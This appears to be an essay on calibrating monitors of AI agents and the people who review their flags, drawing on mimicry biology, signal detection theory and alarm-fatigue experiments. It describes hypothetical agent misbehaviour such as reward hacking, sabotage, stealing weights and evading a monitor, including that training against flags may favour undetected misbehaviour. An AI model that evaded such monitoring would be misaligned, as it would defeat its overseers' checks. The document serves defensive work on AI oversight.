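This payoff is highest when the predator would break even, on average, by attacking an insect at the threshold. If it would gain by attacking such an insect, it should move the threshold to the right, and if it would lose, to the left.

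With these payoffs, when a quarter of the insects are defended, the predator does best to attack 94% of the edible insects and 33% of the defended ones. When three quarters are defended, it should attack only 67% of the edible insects and 6% of the defended ones. Lynn calls an attack on a defended insect a "false alarm," because the predator is looking for food. For a monitor, which looks for misbehavior, the corresponding error is a miss, where it fails to flag misbehavior.

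The theory also predicts how many defended insects the predator attacks. Among 200 insects, the best threshold leads to about 7 attacks on defended insects if 10 are defended, 17 if 70 are, and 9 if 150 are. The number first rises because there are more defended insects to attack by mistake, then falls because the predator becomes much more cautious. Older theories of learning predicted that the number would stay constant or fall. Experiments with birds contradicted those theories, so Lynn proposed the signal detection account.

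Lynn also points out that the curves can overlap even when a young bird sees the difference between two insects, because it may not know which one to avoid. Similarly, a monitor's scores for innocent and misbehaving transcripts may overlap because the transcripts look alike, or because its instructions don't make clear what counts as misbehavior. A developer can fix unclear instructions without giving the monitor any more evidence.

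### When should a monitor raise a flag?

We can derive the best threshold for a monitor in the same way. Suppose the monitor gives a transcript a certain suspicion score. The evidence ratio, L, is how many times more often misbehaving transcripts get that score than innocent ones do. L varies with the score, whereas the likelihood ratio in the previous section, t/f, is the same for every flagged transcript. A transcript that scores far above the threshold has a higher L than one that barely reaches it, because it is stronger evidence of misbehavior.

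If the base rate is p, the odds that this transcript contains misbehavior are L × p/(1 − p). Flagging it is a mistake if it is innocent, and not flagging it is a mistake if it isn't. The monitor should flag the transcript when the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

odds of misbehavior × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

Substituting the odds and solving for L gives the rule:

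flag when L > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The harm from a miss here means how much worse off the developer is for missing the misbehavior than for catching it. The harm from a false alarm is mostly the reviewer's lost time.

For example, take a monitor whose scores form two bell curves with the same spread, one for innocent transcripts and one for misbehaving transcripts, with averages 2.68 standard deviations apart. This is the monitor from the previous section. If its threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the innocent average, it has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. For curves like these, the best threshold, measured in standard deviations above the innocent average, is:

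threshold = d/2 + ln(L required)/d

Here d is the distance between the averages, 2.68, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, the odds against misbehavior are 49 to 1, so the evidence ratio has to exceed 49/100, or 0.49, and the threshold is 1.34 − 0.27, or 1.07. At a base rate of 0.01%, the odds are 9,999 to 1, so the evidence ratio has to exceed about 100, and the threshold rises to 3.06.

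The table gives results for the same five base rates as before. The last column shows how many misbehaving transcripts the monitor misses among 100,000 transcripts.

| Base rate | Evidence ratio needed | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 99.9% | 65% | 61% | 56 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 99% | 33% | 25% | 126 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 95% | 14% | 12% | 108 |
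| 0.1% | 10 | 68% | 1.4% | 5% | 32 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 35% | 0.11% | 3% | 6 or 7 |

At a base rate of 2%, switching to the best threshold lowers precision from 26% to 12% but reduces the total harm from errors. With the old threshold, the monitor misses 300 misbehaving transcripts and raises 4,900 false alarms, which together are as bad as 34,900 false alarms. With the new one, it misses only 108 but raises 13,900 false alarms, which together are as bad as about 24,700. The old threshold would be best at this base rate if a miss were about 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

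So a flag that is probably wrong can still be worth a reviewer's time. With these costs, a flag is worth raising whenever the chance of misbehavior is above 1 in 101, whatever the base rate. A transcript at the best threshold has a 1 in 101 chance of containing misbehavior, and transcripts above it have a higher chance. This is why precision falls only to 3% at a base rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.17% under the old threshold.

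Leaving the threshold unchanged can be worse than having no monitor. Among 100,000 transcripts with a base rate of 0.01%, only 10 contain misbehavior, so missing all of them would be as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms. With the old threshold, the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms to catch eight or nine of the 10. With the best threshold, it would raise about 111 and catch three or four, which is as bad as about 760 false alarms once the misses are counted.

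But rare misbehavior may also be the most dangerous. If a miss did 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any transcript that looked even slightly more like misbehavior than innocent work. At a base rate of 0.01%, it would then catch 91% of the misbehavior with a false-positive rate of 9%. Only one flag in 1,000 would be right, but the developer would still do better to read them all than to ignore them.

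In practice, developers don't know the base rate or the costs exactly. If a developer set the threshold for a base rate of 0.01% when the true rate was 2%, the monitor would miss 65% of the misbehavior, and the total cost would be about five times as high as with the right threshold. The bell curves are also assumed for convenience. At low base rates, the best threshold depends on the few innocent transcripts with extreme scores, which may be more common than a bell curve predicts. And if a monitor gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, developers can't set its threshold this precisely.

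The rule also assumes that each kind of error does the same harm whatever the base rate. In *Live fast and die young*, Masterson reports on a mathematical critique of a similar assumption in studies of prey that flee from predators. Researchers usually applied signal detection theory in a way that predicted prey would flee more readily as predators became more common, but observations often contradicted this. One possible reason is that when danger is everywhere, an animal that fled from every sign of it would have no time to eat.

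Each miss may do less harm as misbehavior becomes more common. If hundreds of transcripts contain the same reward hack, a developer who misses one will probably learn about the problem from another, but missing the only transcript that contains an attempt to steal a model's weights could be disastrous. When misbehavior is rare, if doubling its base rate also halved the harm from each miss, the best threshold for flagging would stay almost the same.

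A bird can attack an insect, avoid it, or taste it and spit it out. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* found that birds tasted and rejected insects most often when mimics were neither very rare nor very common. A developer can similarly run a second check that uses few resources. This is most useful when the first monitor leaves real doubt about what to do, and the developer can then apply the rule again to the combined evidence.

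### Why poor mimics survive

Many mimics are imperfect. Some hoverflies look so unlike wasps that a person can easily tell them apart, even though we might expect natural selection to keep improving the resemblance. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used signal detection theory to show that, beyond a certain point, a closer resemblance gives the mimic little or no further benefit if attacking the defended prey is harmful, the mimic is a poor meal or the mimic is relatively rare. A predator that has a lot to lose avoids anything that looks roughly like the defended prey.

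Similarly, a monitor should have a lower threshold for more dangerous misbehavior. At a base rate of 2%, if a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, our monitor's best threshold would be 2.79 standard deviations above the innocent average, and it would flag 0.26% of innocent transcripts. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the best threshold is low enough that the monitor flags 14% of them, about 54 times as many. Most of the additional false alarms look only vaguely like misbehavior. A reviewer who sees many such flags might conclude that the monitor is bad, even though the developer has set it correctly for a serious danger.

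Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested whether a more unpleasant penalty changes what predators avoid, with 30 people acting as the predators. The participants looked at patterns of blue and yellow pixels and decided whether to attack each one. Attacking a harmless pattern earned a point. Attacking a harmful one lost a point and gave some participants a mild electric shock and others a vibration. Compared with the vibration group, participants who risked a shock avoided harmless patterns that looked less like the harmful ones. They weren't clearly better at avoiding the harmful patterns, which participants overall avoided 93% of the time, but the experiment was too small to rule out an improvement. Pike and Burman note that earlier studies of real animals gave mixed support for the theory.

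Biologists also disagree about how much the theory explains. Kikuchi and Pfennig compare 11 explanations for imperfect mimicry and find the most support for this one, though researchers have thoroughly studied only a few groups of animals. Gilbert accepts that it partly explains why wasps, which are particularly unpleasant to attack, have many poor hoverfly mimics, while the milder bumblebees tend to have more accurate ones. But he argues that even a slight advantage for better mimics should eventually produce good ones unless something counteracts it. He prefers another of Sherratt's ideas, that a mimic may gain by looking a little like several defended species instead of a lot like one.

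This idea suggests a problem for monitors that look for several kinds of misbehavior at once. A transcript in which an agent edits a test, deletes a temporary file and reduces logging might look slightly like reward hacking, sabotage and evasion. Each action could have an ordinary explanation, but a monitor that adds up these slight resemblances might still flag the transcript.

### Signals that are hard to copy

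Mimics also harm the defended prey they copy. A bird that has eaten several hoverflies may attack a wasp by mistake, so a wasp that looked less like a hoverfly could have an advantage. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics*, simulated defended and edible prey evolving together. The defended prey evolved to look different from the edible prey, especially when its appearance could change in several respects at once. Some defended prey became distinctive while staying hard to see, but the more harmful the defended prey was, the more conspicuous its signals became.

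Bright colors may work well as warnings because they are risky to copy. An edible insect that becomes brighter without closely resembling a wasp only becomes easier to find. Sherratt and Franks (2005), in *Do unprofitable prey evolve traits that profitable prey find difficult to exploit?*, argue that this risk to dishonest signalers keeps the signal stable. But defended prey doesn't always evolve to look different from its mimics. Kikuchi and Pfennig point out that a wasp with a new pattern would be rare at first, and that birds wouldn't yet know to avoid it. A mimic usually gains more from matching a new pattern than the defended prey gains from changing its pattern.

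Developers can look for signs that innocent work rarely produces, rather than wait for misbehavior to evolve distinctive ones. For example, they could plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires and flag any agent that tries to use it. Suppose this check catches only 20% of misbehaving transcripts but flags just 0.01% of innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 2,000, and at a base rate of 0.1% about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Developers would still need a broader monitor, because the password check would miss most misbehavior, but reviewers could give the check's flags priority.

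To counter evasion, the developer needs a feature of ordinary work that disguised misbehavior can't easily copy. Host birds face this problem with brood parasites, which lay eggs in their nests that resemble the hosts' own eggs. If the host's eggs evolve new patterns, the parasite has to catch up. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resemblance stays imperfect even though the parasites evolve quickly.

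A developer can do something similar by requiring proof of honest work that is hard to fake. For example, the developer can have a separate machine rerun the tests instead of relying on the agent's statement that they all passed.

### Where the analogy fails

Hoverflies benefit from looking like wasps because birds then avoid them. No similar process pushes innocent transcripts to resemble misbehavior, since being flagged brings no benefit. In nature, good protection can help mimics multiply until they are so common that birds start attacking them again. The number of false alarms has no such limit and depends on the monitor and on what users ask agents to do. A company that starts using agents for security testing may therefore suddenly get many more of them.

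Birds and developers also learn from opposite decisions. A bird finds out whether a striped insect stings only by treating it as harmless and attacking it, whereas a developer usually finds out whether a transcript contains misbehavior only if the monitor flags it as suspicious. A bird that mistakes a wasp for a hoverfly gets stung at once, but a developer whose monitor misses sabotage may not find out for months, or ever. Developers therefore can't rely on experience to correct a threshold that is too high.

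Birds can learn but can't replace their eyes, whereas a developer can rewrite a monitor's instructions, give it access to more evidence or switch to a different AI model within a day. In the equations, the predator mostly moves its threshold between two fixed curves, but a developer can also move the curves further apart. If the averages in our example were four standard deviations apart instead of 2.68, the best threshold at a base rate of 2% would catch 98.5% of the misbehavior with a false-positive rate of 3.4%.

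Training also differs from natural selection because it changes an AI model directly, according to the scores its behavior receives, while a hoverfly species changes only over generations, as some individuals survive and reproduce more than others. If developers penalize an agent whenever a monitor flags it, training may favor misbehavior that the monitor misses, much as birds favor better mimics by eating the worse ones. If developers use flags only to decide what to read, that pressure is weaker, but it remains if they then retrain the agent on what they find. Unlike a hoverfly, which can't choose its stripes, an agent that knows about the monitor may also change its behavior during a single task, without any training.

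## Experiments and field studies on predators

Biologists have tested whether predators ignore a warning signal more often as harmless mimics become more common. They have studied captive and wild predators and compared where mimics and defended prey live. In the analogy to AI monitoring, a mimic is like a false alarm, and attacking an animal despite its warning is like dismissing a flag.

### How predators learn to trust or ignore a warning

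Wild birds in the UK largely ignored a warning pattern until it signalled a bitter taste. Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, put out pastry caterpillars, some green and some black and yellow. While both kinds were edible, neither survived better. In later trials the black-and-yellow ones contained bitter quinine, and birds took fewer of them than the green ones. Because the bitter trials always came second, other changes over time may have contributed to the difference.

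Predators' trust in a warning signal can also fall once mimics appear. Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025), in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, trained great tits on photographs of ants and spiders, each hiding a piece of mealworm that was bitter under the ants and edible under the spiders. Once a bird chose correctly at least 85% of the time, the researchers added photographs of spiders that resemble ants, all with edible mealworm. Birds that had trained only on black ants attacked more ants on the second day with these mimics than on the first, although the statistical evidence was borderline. Birds that had trained on both black and black-and-red ants instead became readier to eat ordinary spiders. There was no comparison group without mimics, so the two extra days of testing might have caused these changes.

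Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, gave 25 lizards bowls of distasteful ants and bowls of edible ants that mimic them. The lizards ate 1.4 times as many distasteful ants when the mimics were close by. That comparison covers only lizards that ate from the nearby mimic bowls, and these lizards may have been hungrier or bolder than the others. In a control run where every bowl held mimics, lizards also ate somewhat more from the nearer bowl, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

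A reviewer who keeps opening flags and finding innocent work is in much the same position as a lizard that keeps finding edible ants. These experiments are a worse guide to how reviewers regain trust in flags, because reviewers, unlike lizards, rarely learn immediately that they were wrong to ignore a warning.

### Tasting before deciding

The experiment in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* tested when wild birds taste prey that may be inedible before deciding whether to eat it. The researchers put out 4,800 mealworms on colored squares in 12 parks, six in Nanning in subtropical China and six in Kyoto, Japan. Mealworms on one color were always edible. On the other color, 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were edible, depending on the park, and the rest contained quinine. The researchers then counted the mealworms that birds had damaged and left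 behind.

They expected the most tasting when about half the prey was harmless. If a share m of the prey is harmless, the variance of an animal's guess about the next one is m(1 − m), which is highest when m is one half. In both cities, birds tasted and rejected the largest share of mealworms where 40% or 60% were edible.

The evidence is weaker when we count only the mealworms that birds attacked. In Kyoto, the share of attacked mealworms that birds rejected still peaked in the middle, but in Nanning it fell steadily as edible mealworms became more common. The Nanning birds may simply have tasted whatever they attacked and left the bitter ones. If birds attacked 20% of the mealworms where 20% were edible, 40% where 40% were, and so on, and rejected every bitter one they attacked, they would reject 16% of all mealworms at the 20% and 80% parks and 24% at the 40% and 60% parks. Rejections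 would then peak in the middle even though the birds never tasted more carefully when they were less certain.

The Kyoto results are better evidence that uncertainty matters. Birds there attacked almost all the prey whatever the mix, and the researchers think this was because cold weather and short days had made them hungry. The peak must therefore come from what the birds did after attacking. But each mix was tested in only one Kyoto park, and how often birds rejected the always-edible color also differed among the parks, which suggests that the parks differed in other ways too.

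Wagner and colleagues saw similar behavior in their lizards. Experienced lizards that hesitated over an ant sometimes touched it with their tongue, then attacked if it was a mimic and walked on if it was distasteful. The researchers didn't measure how this behavior changed with the mix of ants. Together with the Kyoto result, this observation gives moderate support to the idea that animals use a second test most when a signal leaves them uncertain.

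A quick second check can help a reviewer most when a flag is probably false, rather than when it has even odds of being right. In the earlier example, where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer without a second check should act on any flag with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being right. A perfect second check would help most when the chance is exactly 1 in 101, where it would prevent an average loss of 0.99 false alarms per flag. At even odds it would prevent a loss of only 0.5 false alarms per flag, because the reviewer would already be acting on the flag and would be wrong half the time.

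### The same butterflies in two countries

*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) compares two sites where the same two butterfly species occur in different proportions. *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably toxic, and *Adelpha serpa*, its presumed mimic, looks almost identical. The researchers recorded 36 *A. iphiclus* and 22 *A. serpa* at the site in Costa Rica, and 84 *A. iphiclus* and 1 *A. serpa* at the site in Ecuador.

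At each site they put out 500 paper copies of each species for four days, with soft bodies that kept the marks of birds' beaks. They also put out 500 copies of an edible butterfly with a different pattern. Birds attacked the following numbers:

| Paper butterfly | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Defended species | 30 | 10 |
| Mimic | 56 | 9 |
| Edible, different pattern | 52 | 17 |

In Costa Rica, where mimics were common, looking like the defended species gave the mimic no visible protection. In Ecuador, birds attacked the mimic about as rarely as the defended species. This fits the theory, but the Ecuador numbers are small. If birds there had been equally likely to attack the mimic and the edible butterfly, a split at least as uneven as the observed 9 to 17 would occur by chance about one time in six.

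The Costa Rica result also differs from the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that common mimics will increase attacks on both species if birds can't tell them apart. Birds in Costa Rica attacked the defended species only 58% as often as the edible butterfly, almost the same as the 59% in Ecuador. The Costa Rican birds had apparently learned to use a slight difference in the white bands on the wings. In terms of signal detection, they got better at telling the butterflies apart instead of just becoming more willing to attack anything with the pattern.

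Reviewers might respond to frequent false flags in the same way. If authorized security tests cause most of a monitor's false flags, a reviewer may learn to recognize those tests and still take other flags seriously. The reviewer could then make good decisions despite the monitor's low precision. This requires that false flags look different from correct ones, and that the reviewer sees enough of both to learn the difference.

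Finkbeiner and colleagues compared only two places, which differed in more than their mix of butterflies. Birds attacked 189 paper butterflies in Costa Rica but only 56 in Ecuador, counting a fourth pattern at each site. Ecuador may have had fewer birds or more of other things to eat. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which predators with plenty of other prey had little reason to test whether a warning was true, so mimics weakened the warning much less. A busy reviewer might also leave a doubtful flag unopened, but this would in effect dismiss the warning, whereas a bird heeds the warning by moving on to other prey.

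The butterfly counts are also uncertain, because the mimic rarely enters baited traps. Excluding trapped butterflies, there were 18 defended butterflies and 22 mimics in Costa Rica, and 15 defended butterflies and no mimics in Ecuador.

### Mimics where defended prey is rare or absent

Some mimics do well even where the toxic species they resemble is rare. The red-spotted purple, a North American butterfly, mimics the toxic pipevine swallowtail, while its northern form has white bands and isn't a mimic. Ries and Mullen (2008), in *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic*, used 29 years of volunteers' butterfly counts to see where each form lives. The mimetic form persisted even where the swallowtail was rare, but its advantage didn't extend beyond the swallowtail's range. A conference abstract on the counts, *The biogeography of a mimicry complex*, reports that the two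 forms begin to mix where the swallowtail becomes almost absent relative to its mimic. Protection seems to last until the warning is almost always false, and then to fail over a short distance.

Other mimics live far from the species they copy. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) surveyed 12 North American butterfly and snake mimics and found that 10 had ranges extending beyond the defended species' range. The scarlet kingsnake, a harmless mimic of the venomous eastern coral snake, has about 60% of its range in areas without coral snakes.

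The scarlet kingsnake's warning pattern may not protect it outside the coral snakes' range. Pfennig and Mullen describe field experiments in which wild mammals attacked kingsnake replicas more often outside that range than inside it. Outside the range, they also attacked replicas with the warning pattern more often than plain ones. The mimics may survive there because they are too rare for predators to look for, or because kingsnakes from inside the range keep breeding with them. Over a longer period, mimics can lose their warning pattern. According to *Once a Batesian mimic, not always a Batesian mimic* (2008), the white-banded butterflies descend from mimics that reverted to an older pattern, a change strongly linked to the absence of the swallowtail.

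There are three main explanations for why a warning might keep working when it is usually false:

- **A mistake may be very costly.** *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes* found that mimics were often more common than theory allows, and suggests that lethal venom may be part of the reason. But this can't explain protection where there are no coral snakes, because even a huge cost doesn't matter if the chance of paying it is zero.
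- **Predators may move.** A bird that spends part of the year among coral snakes may still avoid their pattern elsewhere. Pfennig and Mullen consider this plausible, but it can't have done much for the red-spotted purple, whose advantage ended with the swallowtail's range.
- **Predators may be slow to change.** More than two months after meeting distasteful ants, Wagner and colleagues' lizards ate the less accurate mimic first in 25 of 30 trials. Some avoidance doesn't depend on learning at all. Pfennig and Mullen cite young herons that avoided venomous sea snakes although they came from places without any.

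The best explanation is the serious harm from attacking defended prey where such prey is rare, and slow change or inborn caution where it is absent. Maps can't confirm these explanations because they show where animals live after many generations of selection, not how any one predator decided.

Reviewers may also judge flags by a base rate that no longer applies. One who has just moved from a project with a lot of sabotage, or who remembers a worse agent from last year, may trust flags more than the current base rate justifies. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A reviewer who got used to a well-behaved agent may keep dismissing flags after a worse agent replaces it, even though the base rate can change as soon as the new agent starts work.

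Researchers can also test predictions about the best threshold at the edge of the coral snakes' range. In theory, predators will avoid anything roughly similar to a coral snake where coral snakes are common, but only very close copies where they are rare. Pfennig and Mullen report that mimics fit this prediction, with the most accurate ones near the edge of the range.

### Making mistakes more painful

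Pike and Burman randomly assigned participants to be penalized with either shocks or vibrations. This let them vary the penalty for an attack while holding everything else constant, which is hard to do in field studies. In harmful patterns, each pixel had an even chance of being blue or yellow. Harmless patterns ranged from 20% to 80% blue, so some looked just like the harmful ones while others were easy to tell apart. Each person first studied 36 labeled examples of each kind and then judged 30 new patterns.

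On average, the harmless patterns the shock group avoided were 5.6 percentage points further from an even mix of colors than those the vibration group avoided. The shock group also took longer than the vibration group to attack patterns that closely resembled the harmful ones, but was no slower when it decided to avoid a pattern.

Signal detection theory also predicts that a harsher penalty leads people to avoid more of the harmful patterns. The odds of doing so were 1.57 times as high in the shock group, but the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to three times as high. Participants already avoided nearly all the harmful patterns, which left little room for improvement. In an earlier experiment that Pike and Burman cite, great tits attacked defended prey less when it tasted worse, but the benefit to the prey's mimics wasn't statistically significant. Pike and Burman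 suggest that a bitter taste may be too mild a penalty to produce the effect.

Their experiment tests only how the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, since the mix of harmful and harmless patterns didn't change. It gives some reason to expect that reviewers who fear a miss will take weaker flags seriously and look at them for longer. But the participants felt the consequences of every mistake on their own wrists, whereas missed sabotage may harm someone else, so telling reviewers that a miss would be serious may have a much smaller effect than a shock.

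### False alarms that keep working

Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that often follow other animals, give alarm calls when they see a predator. Pied babblers, another bird species, flee when they hear these calls. With a drongo on watch, babblers can spend less time looking for danger and more time feeding. But drongos also give false alarms when a babbler has found a large piece of food, and steal what it leaves behind.

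Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert and watched them try to steal food 688 times. A single drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. To test whether this variety helps drongos steal food, the researchers played three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers. When all three calls were the same, the babblers returned to feeding sooner after the third than after the first. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed alert for about as long as before.

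Drongos exploit this. When they tried to rob the same target again, they changed their call about 74% of the time, and more often if the last attempt had failed. After a failure, a new call was also more likely to succeed than the old one.

The babblers discounted the type of call rather than the bird that made it. Reviewers might similarly stop believing flags labeled "possible test tampering" while still trusting a new type of flag from the same monitor. That would be reasonable if the new type were more accurate. But a monitor built on a language model can word its explanation differently every time, which might hold a reviewer's attention even if its flags were no more accurate. Flower and colleagues suggest that animals able to recognize individual callers could resist the trick by judging each caller's record across all its calls. Developers can show reviewers, next to each flag, how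 often the monitor's past flags proved correct, both for that type and overall.

The experiment covered only three calls at a time, and the researchers think that babblers might eventually learn to ignore a drongo's whole repertoire. Unlike a drongo, which gets food from its false alarms, a monitor gains nothing from a false flag. That could change if developers trained it to raise flags that reviewers open rather than flags that turn out to be right.

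## Experiments on people who respond to alarms

After a monitor flags a transcript, a person usually decides whether the flag is right. That person's accuracy also depends on how common misbehavior is in the transcripts they read. For a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts, this is the share of flags that are correct, not the base rate in all traffic. With the monitor from the earlier examples, 26% of flagged transcripts contain misbehavior when the base rate is 2%. When the base rate is 0.1%, only 1.7% do, so reviewers read about 60 transcripts for each real case.

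### Missing rare cases

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, which finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

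People may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or because they stop looking sooner. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a considerably larger share of the weapons, mainly because they demanded stronger evidence. But the 2021 paper's own participants also answered faster when targets were rare and sometimes missed even unmistakable ones, which stricter judgment alone wouldn't explain.

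Eye tracking can help show whether people miss a rare target because they never look at it or because they look at it without recognizing it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, recorded the eye movements of 32 students who looked for a T or an O among 24 shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the displays. The students found 68% of the targets, never looked at about 18%, and looked at the other 14% without recognizing them. Inattention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

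These causes need different fixes in a review queue. A monitor that points to the suspicious passage would help reviewers who stop reading before they reach the agent's bad action. Reviewers who read the passage but give the agent the benefit of the doubt need clearer rules about what counts as misbehavior.

The low-prevalence effect also complicates the choice of threshold. At a base rate of 2%, lowering the example monitor's threshold raised its sensitivity from 85% to 95% but cut its precision from 26% to 12%. If reviewers recognized 80% of the real cases flagged at the old threshold but only 70% at the new one, where real cases are a smaller share of the flags, the monitor and reviewers together would catch 68% of the misbehavior with the old threshold and 66.5% with the new one. The reviewers would also have far more flags to read. The 80% and 70% are invented, but a developer could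 measure the real figures before lowering a threshold.

### Ignoring alarms that are often false

A reviewer may also leave flags unopened. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If 60% of alarms were true, for example, they would respond to about 60% of all alarms. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

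Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 26% of flags are correct, and ignoring a correct flag is as bad as opening a false one, a reviewer who ignores every flag makes the right choice 74% of the time. A reviewer who opens a random 26% of them makes the right choice only 62% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²). If ignoring a correct flag is 100 times as bad as opening a false one, the reviewer should open them all.

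Matching would also distort a developer's statistics. At a base rate of 10%, the monitor raises 8,500 correct flags per 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers who match its 65% precision would open about 5,600 of them. At a base rate of 2%, they would open about 440 of 1,700 correct flags. So if misbehavior fell to a fifth of its earlier level, confirmed cases would fall to less than a twelfth of theirs. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because reviewers can use a flag's score or description to decide whether to open it.

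False alarms can do more harm than an equal number of misses. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 rounds. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 rounds without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

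| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.4 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.9 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.9 seconds |

Students who got frequent false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They responded to 93% of the true alarms, but apparently checked the gauge before acting. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent. Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures still responded, when it sounded, as fast as students with a perfect alarm. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms but never missed a failure had no reason to watch the gauge during silence, yet they tracked the target worse during silence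 than students with a perfect alarm.

The experiment was small, and real monitors rarely have a false-positive rate near 80%. The students also learned after each round whether they had been right, so they knew when the alarm had missed something. Reviewers usually don't find out what a monitor has missed, so they may trust it too much when it raises no flag.

### Widening the definition

When cases become rarer, people can also respond by counting more things as cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 21 students to decide whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call purplish dots blue, though they had rejected those dots earlier. Students who saw a constant mix didn't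 change their judgments.

The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked them to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer dots blue. The experiment most like reviewing flags used 240 proposals for scientific studies, which participants approved or rejected as if they sat on an ethics board. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

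This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect, where people become less willing to call something a target. Lyu and colleagues found that feedback determines which effect occurs. They showed 51 people blue and purple dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Participants called fewer dots blue when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and more when they didn't. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and try to correct for it, whereas people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

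Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern in visual search. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. Without feedback, another 98 participants showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. However, Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners without feedback showed neither effect.

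Reviewers of AI transcripts get little feedback, so their definition of misbehavior may widen as agents improve. Suppose a company's reviewers see 100 clear cases and 200 borderline ones in January. They count all the clear cases and 30% of the borderline ones as misbehavior, and report 160 cases. By June, better training has halved the clear cases to 50, but reviewers now count 55% of the 200 borderline ones, so they again report 160 and the company would conclude that nothing had improved.

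The feedback reviewers get may instead make them stricter about which flags they uphold. A reviewer who upholds a flag may later hear from an engineer that the transcript was harmless, but one who wrongly dismisses a flag may never find out. Lyu and colleagues say, however, that the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown. Either way, the company can't safely compare counts from different months unless it checks whether its reviewers still apply the same standard. It could mix some borderline transcripts from January into June's queue, without their dates, and see whether reviewers give the same verdicts.

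### When an AI labels something safe

An automated verdict can also influence the reviewer directly. James Bono of Microsoft tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), using the company's AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that employees had reported. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the most suspicious emails first. The third saw the emails in that order but didn't know about the agent.

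The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by switching verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each queue contained one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" ones were correct.

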